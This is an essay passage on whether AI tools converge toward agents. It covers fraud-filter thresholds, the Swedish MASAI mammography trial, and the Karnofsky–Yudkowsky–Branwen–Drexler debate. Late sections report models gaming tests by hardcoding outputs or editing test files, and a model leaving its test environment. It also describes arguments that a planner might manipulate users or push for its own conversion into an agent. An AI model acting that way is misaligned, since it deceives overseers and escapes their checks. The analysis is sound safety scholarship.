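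Google then began to add actions. From August 2025, some subscribers could ask AI Mode to find a restaurant table for a particular time and party size. It checks several booking sites and lists the free tables, with links to complete the reservation. In November 2025 Google added a feature that phones local shops to ask whether they have an item in stock, and another that buys a product when its price falls to a level the customer has set, once the customer confirms the purchase. In January 2026 it announced a checkout inside AI Mode for some American retailers.

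The customer still approves each purchase, but the software chooses the steps that lead up to it, and phoning a shop is already an action. Search therefore supports the claim of convergence. The search engine, the most widely used tool of its era, remained a tool while nobody could build software to run errands reliably, and its owner started adding errands soon after language models made them practical. The ranking system itself is still not an agent, but it now supplies pages to one.

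### From a probability to a decision

A classifier's probability doesn't lead to an action until someone decides how high it must be to justify one. Suppose a card company's model estimates a probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent, and the company can decline the payment or approve it. Assume that correct decisions cost the company nothing. Declining an honest payment is a false alarm, and approving a fraudulent one is a miss.

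If the company declines, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cost of false alarm. If it approves, the expected cost is *p* × cost of miss. Declining is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of false alarm < *p* × cost of miss

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a false alarm costs $5 in staff time and goodwill and a miss costs $95, the threshold is 5/(5 + 95) = 0.05. At a probability of 0.04, declining the payment would cost $4.80 on average and approving it $3.80, so the company should approve it. At 0.10, declining would cost $4.50 and approving $9.50, so the company should decline it, even though nine out of ten such payments are legitimate.

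The threshold depends on how much the company loses on a fraudulent payment. If it loses only $20, the threshold rises to 0.20, and if it loses $1,995, the threshold drops to 0.0025. The model is the same in both cases. People decide how readily the software acts by choosing the costs.

A cheap check by a person can greatly reduce how often a company should refuse a charge automatically. Suppose the company can text the cardholder for 50 cents, and the reply always settles the matter. Approving without asking is then cheapest only when the probability of fraud is below about 0.5 percent, and declining without asking only when it is above 90 percent. In between, the company should ask. Without the check, automatic refusals would start at 5 percent. Hospitals can likewise use a score to decide which cases need more human attention.

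### Spam and card fraud

Email providers cannot ask a person about every message, so spam filters act on their own. A simple filter starts with the odds that any message is spam. For each word in the message, it multiplies those odds by how often the word appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 1. "Prize" appears in 4 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate mail, a ratio of 40. "Meeting" appears in 1 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate mail, a ratio of 0.2. The odds that a message with both words is spam are therefore 40 × 0.2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

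Like MYCIN's formula for combining evidence, this calculation assumes that each clue is independent, so it overstates the evidence when two words usually appear together. Modern filters use more flexible models and other evidence, such as the sender's record, but the final step is still to compare the probability of spam with a threshold. If losing an honest message is 99 times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the threshold is 0.99 and the message above goes to the inbox. Providers can let the filter act without approval because its mistakes are usually easy to undo. A misfiled message sits in a junk folder, and when the user moves it back, the filter gains a corrected example.

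Card companies also have to decide at once, because the customer is waiting at the till. Their feedback is worse, because they eventually find out whether an approved payment was fraudulent but may never find out whether a declined one was. A model trained only on approved payments learns little about those the previous model declined. To get better data, a company can approve a small random share of suspicious payments and cover the resulting fraud losses.

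Criminals also adapt to the filters. Spammers misspell the words that filters catch, and thieves test stolen cards with small purchases. Both filters therefore operate in a closed loop, and engineers have to retrain them often. But neither filter needs to plan, because the threshold rule only compares two fixed actions for one message or one payment. A wrongly declined customer may cancel the card months later, but the rule accounts for that only as part of the $5 cost that someone entered.

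### The Swedish mammography trial

In radiology, software usually advises a doctor, who makes the decision. The best evidence on how well this works comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial within Sweden's national breast-screening program, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial tested whether an AI score could identify which mammograms need two readers and which need only one.

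Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The software was Transpara, a commercial neural network trained on mammograms from several screening populations. It gives suspicious areas a raw score from 0 to 98 and converts the highest into an overall score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of exams at each level, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read exams that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

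The score therefore automated one step by removing the second reader from most exams. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The main results come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

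| Measure | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled but without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings of mammograms | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Doctors did 44 percent fewer readings, so the additional detections did not come from them doing more work.

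The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggest. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of 12 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the rates is 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with a large fall, no change or a modest rise. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did. Interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive (75 against 89) and less often large (38 against 48), but the researchers report these differences only descriptively.

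Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught: 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. The increase with AI was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some would probably have appeared at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

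Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says the technical hurdle is low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. MYCIN's builders never managed to connect their program to existing systems.

### Doctors who defer, and software without a doctor

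A radiologist who decides every case may still follow the software too closely. In a mammography experiment and an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors with training in AI. By Carlsmith's argument, a doctor's final approval makes little difference if the doctor always accepts the software's advice.

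Doctors may also lose practice. In a randomized trial, software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a separate study, detection without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors had used such software routinely. That study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may explain the fall. If the software did cause it, removing the software would leave patients worse off than before it was introduced, and a tool that people cannot easily stop using has some influence over the decision.

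A few medical classifiers work without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system checked retinal photographs of 900 people with diabetes for damage. It correctly identified 87.2 percent of those with the eye disease and 90.7 percent of those without it, and no eye specialist checked its results at the time. Breast screening may be moving in the same direction. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal mammograms with no direct review by a radiologist. Blake's article appeared on a trade news site and is weak evidence for such a large step. If it is correct, the software goes further than the MASAI method, which cut the number of readers from two to one for most exams but always kept at least one.

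### Authorized devices and how much doctors use them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. Its update of September 4, 2026 contains 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency authorized 42 of them in the two decades to 2015, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of the entries are radiology devices. The FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is incomplete.

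Almost all of these devices are built to advise. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 entries by function and found that 57.5 percent interpret images or signals and 28 percent support clinical decisions or make predictions. Most of the rest plan treatment or take measurements. About one entry in four is an imaging system rather than a separate program, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so a hospital may acquire the AI by replacing a scanner.

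The number of authorizations is a poor measure of use, and the records of use differ widely. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched American insurance claims for AI services that have their own billing codes. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors used these services for 8,272 of almost 16 million patients, or about one in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 to 6,939, and a single service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, accounted for three quarters of all uses. Use was higher in Medicare, the public insurer for mostly older Americans. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts 4,135 claims in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023, although a clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic may account for part of the increase.

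Claims data omit any AI that a hospital uses without billing for it separately, which probably includes most software that marks findings on scans. Surveys cover more of it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that, in the college's 2025 census, 75 percent of radiology departments in the United Kingdom used AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier, and 58 percent used it to help find features on scans. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes an American survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47 percent of whom had introduced AI for detecting cancer. Such surveys count a department as a user whether it runs the software on every scan or only on a few.

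The British census also found that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall. MASAI cut readings by 44 percent, perhaps because the Swedish method used the AI's score to remove a whole reading, whereas software that marks features on a scan gives a radiologist something more to check. In cancer treatment, software outlines tumors and organs and a doctor corrects the result. Of the British centers that used this software, 76 percent said it reduced their workload. A tool can save a lot of labor while a person still makes the decision, provided the tool replaces a step of the work.

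Evidence of benefit to patients is much scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. Most devices reached the market because they resembled an earlier one, a route that rarely requires a trial. Medical classifiers are therefore a better example of AI that has stayed non-agentic than of AI with large proven value.

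### How far automation went

Connecting a score to an automatic action has been common, and it has rarely changed what the system optimizes.

| System | What the software does without approval | What its objective covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ad ranking | Places the ad and sets the price | One showing |
| Automated bidding | Bids in each auction | Results over a budget |
| Spam filter | Moves the message | One message |
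| Card-fraud filter | Declines the payment | One payment |
| MASAI score | Assigns one radiologist or two | One exam |
| Autonomous eye screening | Issues the result | One exam |
| Errands in AI Mode | Searches booking sites, phones shops | One task in several steps |

All seven systems do something on their own, so a definition of "agent" based only on execution would include them all. The threshold rule also selects the action with the lower expected cost, which is how decision theory describes a rational agent. But a fraud filter has only two possible actions and evaluates them one step ahead. It doesn't plan a sequence of actions or act to improve its position for the next payment. In five of the seven rows, the software makes a single decision and starts again with the next case.

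The amount of automation seems to depend more on speed, volume and the harm an error would do than on how good the classifier is. An ad auction happens too fast for a person to take part, and a misplaced email is easy to recover. A missed cancer can cause serious, irreversible harm, and a doctor is legally responsible for it, so a radiologist remained in the process even after the software performed well in a large trial. These factors affect whether a company or hospital automates a decision, and they apply to a simple if-then rule as much as to a neural network.

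Automated bidding and the errands in AI Mode are the exceptions, and both involve jobs that take several steps. An advertising budget has to last until the evening, and a booking involves several websites. Companies built software that plans because customers wanted the whole job done. After more than two decades of heavy commercial use, the click models and ranking systems inside these products still score one item at a time.

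## The argument that tools give way to agents

Search and advertising software has moved from giving answers to taking actions, and since 2011 writers on AI safety have argued about whether far more capable systems will do the same. They were mainly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An AGI that only gave advice seemed less dangerous than one that acted, so it mattered whether anyone could build the advisory kind and whether it would survive competition.

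### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Holden Karnofsky came to the subject as a charity evaluator at GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted any future AGI to have goals compatible with human ones. In a phone call and emails from May and June 2011, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, discussed whether its work was necessary (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

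Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program interprets the user's request as a goal, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, and reports the action that best serves the goal to the user. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step went beyond what people and computers could already do.

Tallinn answered that a programmer could turn this program into an agent with a trivial addition, a main loop that repeatedly asks for the best next action and carries it out. If several groups owned such systems, each would also be under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right about the loop and agreed about the pressure, but didn't think the pressure mattered much. He argued that the first group to switch on its system would have a decisive lead, and that even a greedy owner would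 have good reason not to let the system act on its own. That argument works only if one group gets far ahead, so it doesn't help much when several companies sell similar products.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, developed the idea into a public criticism of the institute, which Karnofsky posted on the forum LessWrong on May 11, 2012. The essay divides the work of an AI system into two steps:

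1. Calculate which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given the existing data *D*.
2. Either execute *A* (an agent), or show the user *A*, its likely effects and the alternatives (a tool).

When programmers can separate the steps, they can choose the tool version of step 2. A Google Maps user who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and look at another. Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, spoke its answers on television but could just as easily have listed candidate answers with a score for each.

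Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be the "default picture" of how AGI will work. One reason was that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. The other was that intelligence seemed to require considering and scoring actions before executing any of them, so a programmer could leave out the execution. He was less sure of the second reason.

The essay also answers three objections. It argues that if AGI requires a program that improves its own code, people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. If the program needs more data, it could recommend what to collect, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. And if someone builds an agent anyway in a race for power, that person would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy would be security.

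The answer about data is a large concession, because people also turn ordinary tools into agents by dropping reviews as the tools prove reliable. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described this process. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

### Yudkowsky's reply

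Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later in 2012. He argued that a tool AGI was neither the natural default nor much easier to make safe, though he did not call it impossible.

Against Karnofsky's generalization that software by default advises people rather than acting, Yudkowsky pointed out that people mostly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking for approval, and factory robots and high-speed trading programs also act on their own. In most software, getting human advice would take too much time or effort, or add too little. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's generalization, but it gives little support to the idea that AI converges on agents. A fuel controller carries out its own decisions, as a spam filter does, but it plans only a moment ahead.

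Yudkowsky argues that reporting a plan to the user, which seems harmless, can be unsafe. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, the user may have no way to check the claim. If the designers then reward the program for plans that users understand or believe, it will select its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and ends his life, so the forecast comes true at no cost.

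Karnofsky's sketch avoids this failure because it scores the action rather than the report. The risk arises when the objective includes what happens after someone reads the report, as it does for a performatively optimal predictor.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculation could be as simple as the sketch. No computer can check every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, mathematicians took decades to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. A planner that outperformed people on open-ended problems would have to invent new search methods, so it would already be deciding what to compute.

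### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone else on the project. For almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could have the same effect without saying so openly, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

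The word "want" in the title is misleading because the argument doesn't require the tool to have desires. If someone asks a chat assistant how to keep an inbox sorted, it might suggest connecting an assistant to the mailbox simply because that is good advice.

Armstrong's argument applies to tools that can consider plans about software, including themselves, and it depends on a person carrying out the plan. Critics in the comments objected that a tool stops once it has answered, and that Google Maps does not direct people to places they didn't ask for. Stopping does not protect against an answer that is a plan for building an agent. Google Maps avoids this problem because it searches only over roads. Someone in the same discussion replied that the conclusion holds for a toy setup, but that applying it to the real world is the harder question.

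### A person in the loop

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which dates from 2016, makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic one relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes a share *h* of the original time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

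1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the overall speedup approaches 1/*h* as *s* grows. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so *h* = 0.5 and the speedup can never exceed two. A job that takes ten minutes, five for the person and five for the machine, would still take at least five minutes however fast the machine became.

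| Machine's part | Whole job | Overall speedup | Further speedup from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 | 2 times |
| 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 3 seconds | 5.05 minutes | 1.98 | 101 times |

The last column shows why the pressure to remove the person increases. At first, doing so only doubles the speed. Once the machine needs just three seconds, the person accounts for almost all the remaining time, and a company might accept a somewhat less accurate system to save that time.

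Branwen adds that human involvement can make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

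How much these arguments matter depends on the job. Amdahl's law limits how fast one job can be finished when the steps follow one another. That limit matters to a trader competing over microseconds, but a hospital with a backlog of scans can hire another reader. Sometimes the person takes up very little of the total time. If a committee takes three days to choose a drug from the software's shortlist and the clinical trial takes three years, removing the committee saves about 0.3 percent of the time.

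A company can also have a person review only some of the jobs. If the reviewer sees one job in 20, the five minutes of review average out to 15 seconds per job. With a three-second machine, the average job takes 18 seconds, about 33 times faster than the original ten minutes. The machine acts alone on the other 19 jobs, so Branwen is right that speed favors automatic execution. But a card-fraud filter already works this way with an objective that covers one payment, so Amdahl's law does not imply a need for software that pursues a goal over months.

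Another part of the economic case is what customers want. People want to be at their destination without driving, Branwen writes, not to be given good directions. Branwen also cites YouTube's move to reinforcement learning as a case of an agent replacing a tool, and argues that the pressure to adopt agents "will always be there", although regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop their adoption.

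### Choosing what to learn

Branwen considers the argument about intelligence more important. A system that can choose its data, computations and experiments will learn more than one that can't, so agents should be better even at answering questions.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a metal part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and engineers want to find it to within one degree. If they test copies of the part at random temperatures, they need about a thousand tests, because most tests fall far from the limit and add nothing. Ten tests are enough if they always test the middle of the remaining range, since each result halves it. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

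For some skills, passive data contain almost nothing useful. A million random movements of a robot arm might not include a single successful grip, whereas a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts will soon produce some. AlphaGo first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. In 2011 Karnofsky had accepted that trial and error could succeed in games, where programmers can simulate the rules exactly, but he doubted that it could produce general intelligence, because nobody could simulate the whole world.

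Branwen counts many different things as actions, however, including attention (a method by which a neural network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input), the choice of training examples, and the automatic design of new networks. A translation model that uses all three still returns a sentence, and the reader decides what to do with it. The temperature search picks its own tests but ends when it finds the limit. These examples are good evidence that the best tools involve decisions during training and computation, but they don't establish that the finished product has to act on the world.

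*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design that uses this difference. A separate program, called a scaffold, runs searches, simulations and code under explicit rules, and the predictor only receives the results. The scaffold may use a tool only to reduce the error on the current question. If a trained component picks the tools, its training must reward better answers rather than effects on the world. This would capture much of the benefit of choosing data, at least where searching and computing are enough. The paper argues for this design without testing it against competing agents, and full agents are outside its scope.

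### The superset proof

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also gives a parenthetical proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool, and better where actions help. The agent can always choose to only give answers, in which case it is a tool.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, which can only answer, and *A* the set open to an agent, which can answer and act. Every policy in *T* is also in *A*, so for any measure of value V:

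max over π in *A* of V(π) ≥ max over π in *T* of V(π)

The inequality is correct because adding options can never lower the maximum. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while customers have to choose between the systems that companies have managed to train.

Training may not find the best policy, and a larger set of policies is harder to search. Branwen acknowledges part of this problem by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. If the best possible agent is worth 100 and the best possible tool 90, but training achieves only 75 percent of the agent's potential value and 95 percent of the tool's, the trained tool is worth 85.5 and the trained agent 75.

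Training also maximizes a measurable stand-in for value, and a model that can take more actions has more ways to raise its score without doing the job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values or by changing the tests. A model that can only suggest code can still suggest a bad shortcut, but it can't edit the test file.

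As with card payments, the cost of errors determines whether a human check is worth paying for. If the person catches every mistake, checking pays when:

error rate × cost of an error > cost of a check

If software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and a check costs $3, the check is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than $150. A shop that handles $40 refunds should let the software act alone, while a hospital should keep the check. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the break-even point rises to $1,500, so better software makes more checks unprofitable. A reviewer who catches only half the mistakes doubles the break-even point.

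Whether a tool is better than an agent also depends on how hard it is to check an answer. A programmer can run suggested code against tests, which takes far less time than writing it. Nobody can confirm by inspection that Yudkowsky's hypothetical protein will fold as predicted. If checking takes as long as doing the work, a tool saves no labor, and if nobody can check the answer at all, human approval only adds delay. Tools have the clearest advantage where errors are serious and a quick check catches most of them.

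A defender of the proof can reply that a good agent would request a check whenever one was worthwhile, so it would still match the tool. But the owner then has to rely on the agent to identify when it is likely to be wrong. The proof also assumes that an unused option adds no work or expense, but in practice it can. If a hospital's software can order drugs, the hospital has to secure that ability against mistakes and attackers even if the software never uses it. An insurer may charge more, and a regulator may require a trial.

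Liability could also lead a vendor to prefer selling a tool even when an agent would produce more total benefit. When a doctor acts on a program's advice, much of the legal responsibility may stay with the doctor. If the program acts alone, more of it may fall on the hospital or the vendor.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that the most advanced AI will be a single agent. He argues that researchers had taken an idealized model of a human decision-maker and applied it to machines. He proposes looking instead at how people develop AI systems and what tasks the systems perform. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence comes from a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. To plan a bridge, for example, one service might propose designs, another simulate the loads and a third estimate the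 costs, while engineers choose among the results.

Drexler's prediction allowed for agents. In a passage that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, he describes them as "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress depends on them. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he expected AI tools to increasingly automate AI research, until the whole process exceeded human ability without containing an agent.

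The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to this sort of plan in 2014, in a passage that Branwen reprints. He argued that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. General-purpose language models have weakened this objection, because one model can supply thousands of services.

A harder problem is that several tools can form an agent together, a possibility that *AGI Safety Literature Review* also mentions. Like the four models in Carlsmith's automated company, the bridge services would form an agent if a program took over the engineers' choices. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on people continuing to set the tasks and judge the results, but Amdahl's law gives companies a reason to automate that work.

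Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. This fairly describes some current products. A coding agent that works on one assignment for several hours and then stops is an agent by the definition used here, but it also resembles a Drexler service because its job is limited. Drexler's view that agents are unnecessary for progress has held up less well. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, two OpenAI researchers said in July 2025 that they had used the company's latest agent to help train a better version of itself.

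### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares now put more weight on training. They argue that training AI systems to be more effective at harder and longer tasks makes the systems more driven and more like agents, whether or not anyone intended it. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which left its test environment to fix a broken test. They also argue that companies are building agents on purpose, because users want them and investors are enthusiastic.

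These two explanations are hard to separate. The models in the o1 and Claude incidents could already run commands or edit files, so the incidents are evidence about how agents behave, but only weak evidence that a tool becomes an agent by itself. When a company deliberately trains a model to act, nobody can tell from the product whether the model would have remained a tool under different training.

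Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious argument in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They accept that a system could in theory reach superhuman ability without being an agent, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive and companies will want to reduce it. This is close to Branwen's economic argument, but without the claim that tools must be less intelligent.

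Genewein and colleagues also question whether a system that answers questions in a persistent world is a tool, and describe it as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. If its goal is to minimize its future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users toward easier questions. This argument depends on the goal including future errors. A myopic objective does not reward making later questions easier, though the outer loop may reintroduce the incentive.

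### Three versions of the claim

Writers in this debate often move between three different claims, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Agents take over the jobs that tools do | For years, customers keep choosing a tool although a competent, legal agent costs about the same |
| Frontier | The most capable systems are agents | Given the same model and computing budget, answer-only systems keep matching agents on the hardest tasks |
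| Existence | Somebody always builds agents | Everyone who could build capable agents holds back for years, although building them would pay |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to the replacement claim when it makes the sweeping statement that "Tools naturally evolve toward agency". Branwen qualifies the claim by expecting customers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". The qualification is reasonable, but a defender of the claim could use it to explain away any tool that survives. They could also cite regulation, or say that pressure hasn't yet had its effect. A fair test needs a time limit and a job for which a good agent is already on sale. Expert systems and search engines lasted a long time before 2020, but they don't meet the second condition because customers had no competent agent to choose. Driverless taxis are a better case in cities that permit them.

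The test also has to measure the share of trips, purchases or diagnoses in which people choose the action. If that share is shrinking, agents are replacing tools. How often tools run is a poor measure because agents use tools too. A driverless taxi calls a route scorer on every trip, so replacing drivers can increase the use of tools.

An unequal computing budget can invalidate a test of the frontier claim, because an agent that spends ten hours on a problem will often beat a model that answers in a minute, even if acting contributed nothing. The result also depends on the kind of task. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Such work involves so many edits and test runs that an answer-only system can hardly compete, which supports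 the frontier claim for software. Their list also includes mathematical proofs, but a proof is itself an answer, which a person or a proof-checking program can verify however long the search took. If systems that only write proofs keep up with agents that run their own experiments, the frontier claim is wrong for mathematics.

The existence claim is already true of narrow agents, such as software that bids for advertisements. The dispute is about highly capable agents with long horizons, and the claim would be false only if every company and government able to build them refrained indefinitely. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the race for power by proposing security against such projects, which accepts that somebody may try. Even if tools earned 99 percent of all AI revenue, a single capable agent would make the existence claim true, so figures on deployed value are mainly evidence about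 whether agents will replace tools.

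## How recommender systems came to optimize engagement in a closed loop

A recommender system chooses which films, videos, posts or products each user sees. Branwen cites YouTube's adoption of reinforcement learning as a case of an agent replacing a tool, but engineering papers from YouTube and other companies describe a slower and less complete change. In 2006 the best-known task in the field was predicting how many stars a customer would give a film. Companies later began predicting engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, watch time and return visits. A few then trained systems to increase engagement hours or days after a recommendation.

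### Predicting stars

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that when Netflix mainly rented DVDs by mail, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to the first team to predict ratings with an error at least 10 percent lower than Netflix's own. It released more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, and tested the entries on about 3 million ratings it had held back.

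The most successful method was matrix factorization, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe from their experience on a leading team. It represents each film *i* and each user *u* by a short list of numbers called factors. The predicted rating is:

r̂(*u*, *i*) = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average rating of all films, b_i is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_u is the same for the user's ratings. The last term multiplies each of the film's factors by the user's interest in that factor and adds the results. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and a critical user named Joe gives 0.3 less, so the predicted rating is 3.9. If there are also two factors, romance and spectacle, and *Titanic* has 1.0 and 0.5 on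 them while Joe has −0.6 and 0.4, the last term is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, and the prediction falls to 3.5.

Nobody tells the computer what the factors mean. It searches for the numbers that minimize the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values that discourages it from fitting noise:

sum of (r − r̂)² + λ(|q_i|² + |p_u|² + b_i² + b_u²)

If the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.5 stars and he gives it three, training adjusts the numbers for Joe and the film to lower the prediction. In the Netflix data, one factor separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious dramas with strong female leads.

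A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky won the Netflix Prize in July 2009 with an improvement of 10.06 percent. Netflix had already put two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest into use, but it never adopted the full winning system. It judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, according to a company statement quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. Netflix was also moving to streaming, which let it record what people played, how they watched and which recommendations they ignored, and predicted star ratings became a minor part of its system.

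### From clicks to watch time

YouTube originally chose its suggestions to produce views, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In 2012 it changed the target to watch time. It announced that it would favor videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", and told creators that shortening their videos would not help, because it valued a video's contribution to a longer session. YouTube was therefore trying to increase viewing beyond a single video years before it described any use of reinforcement learning.

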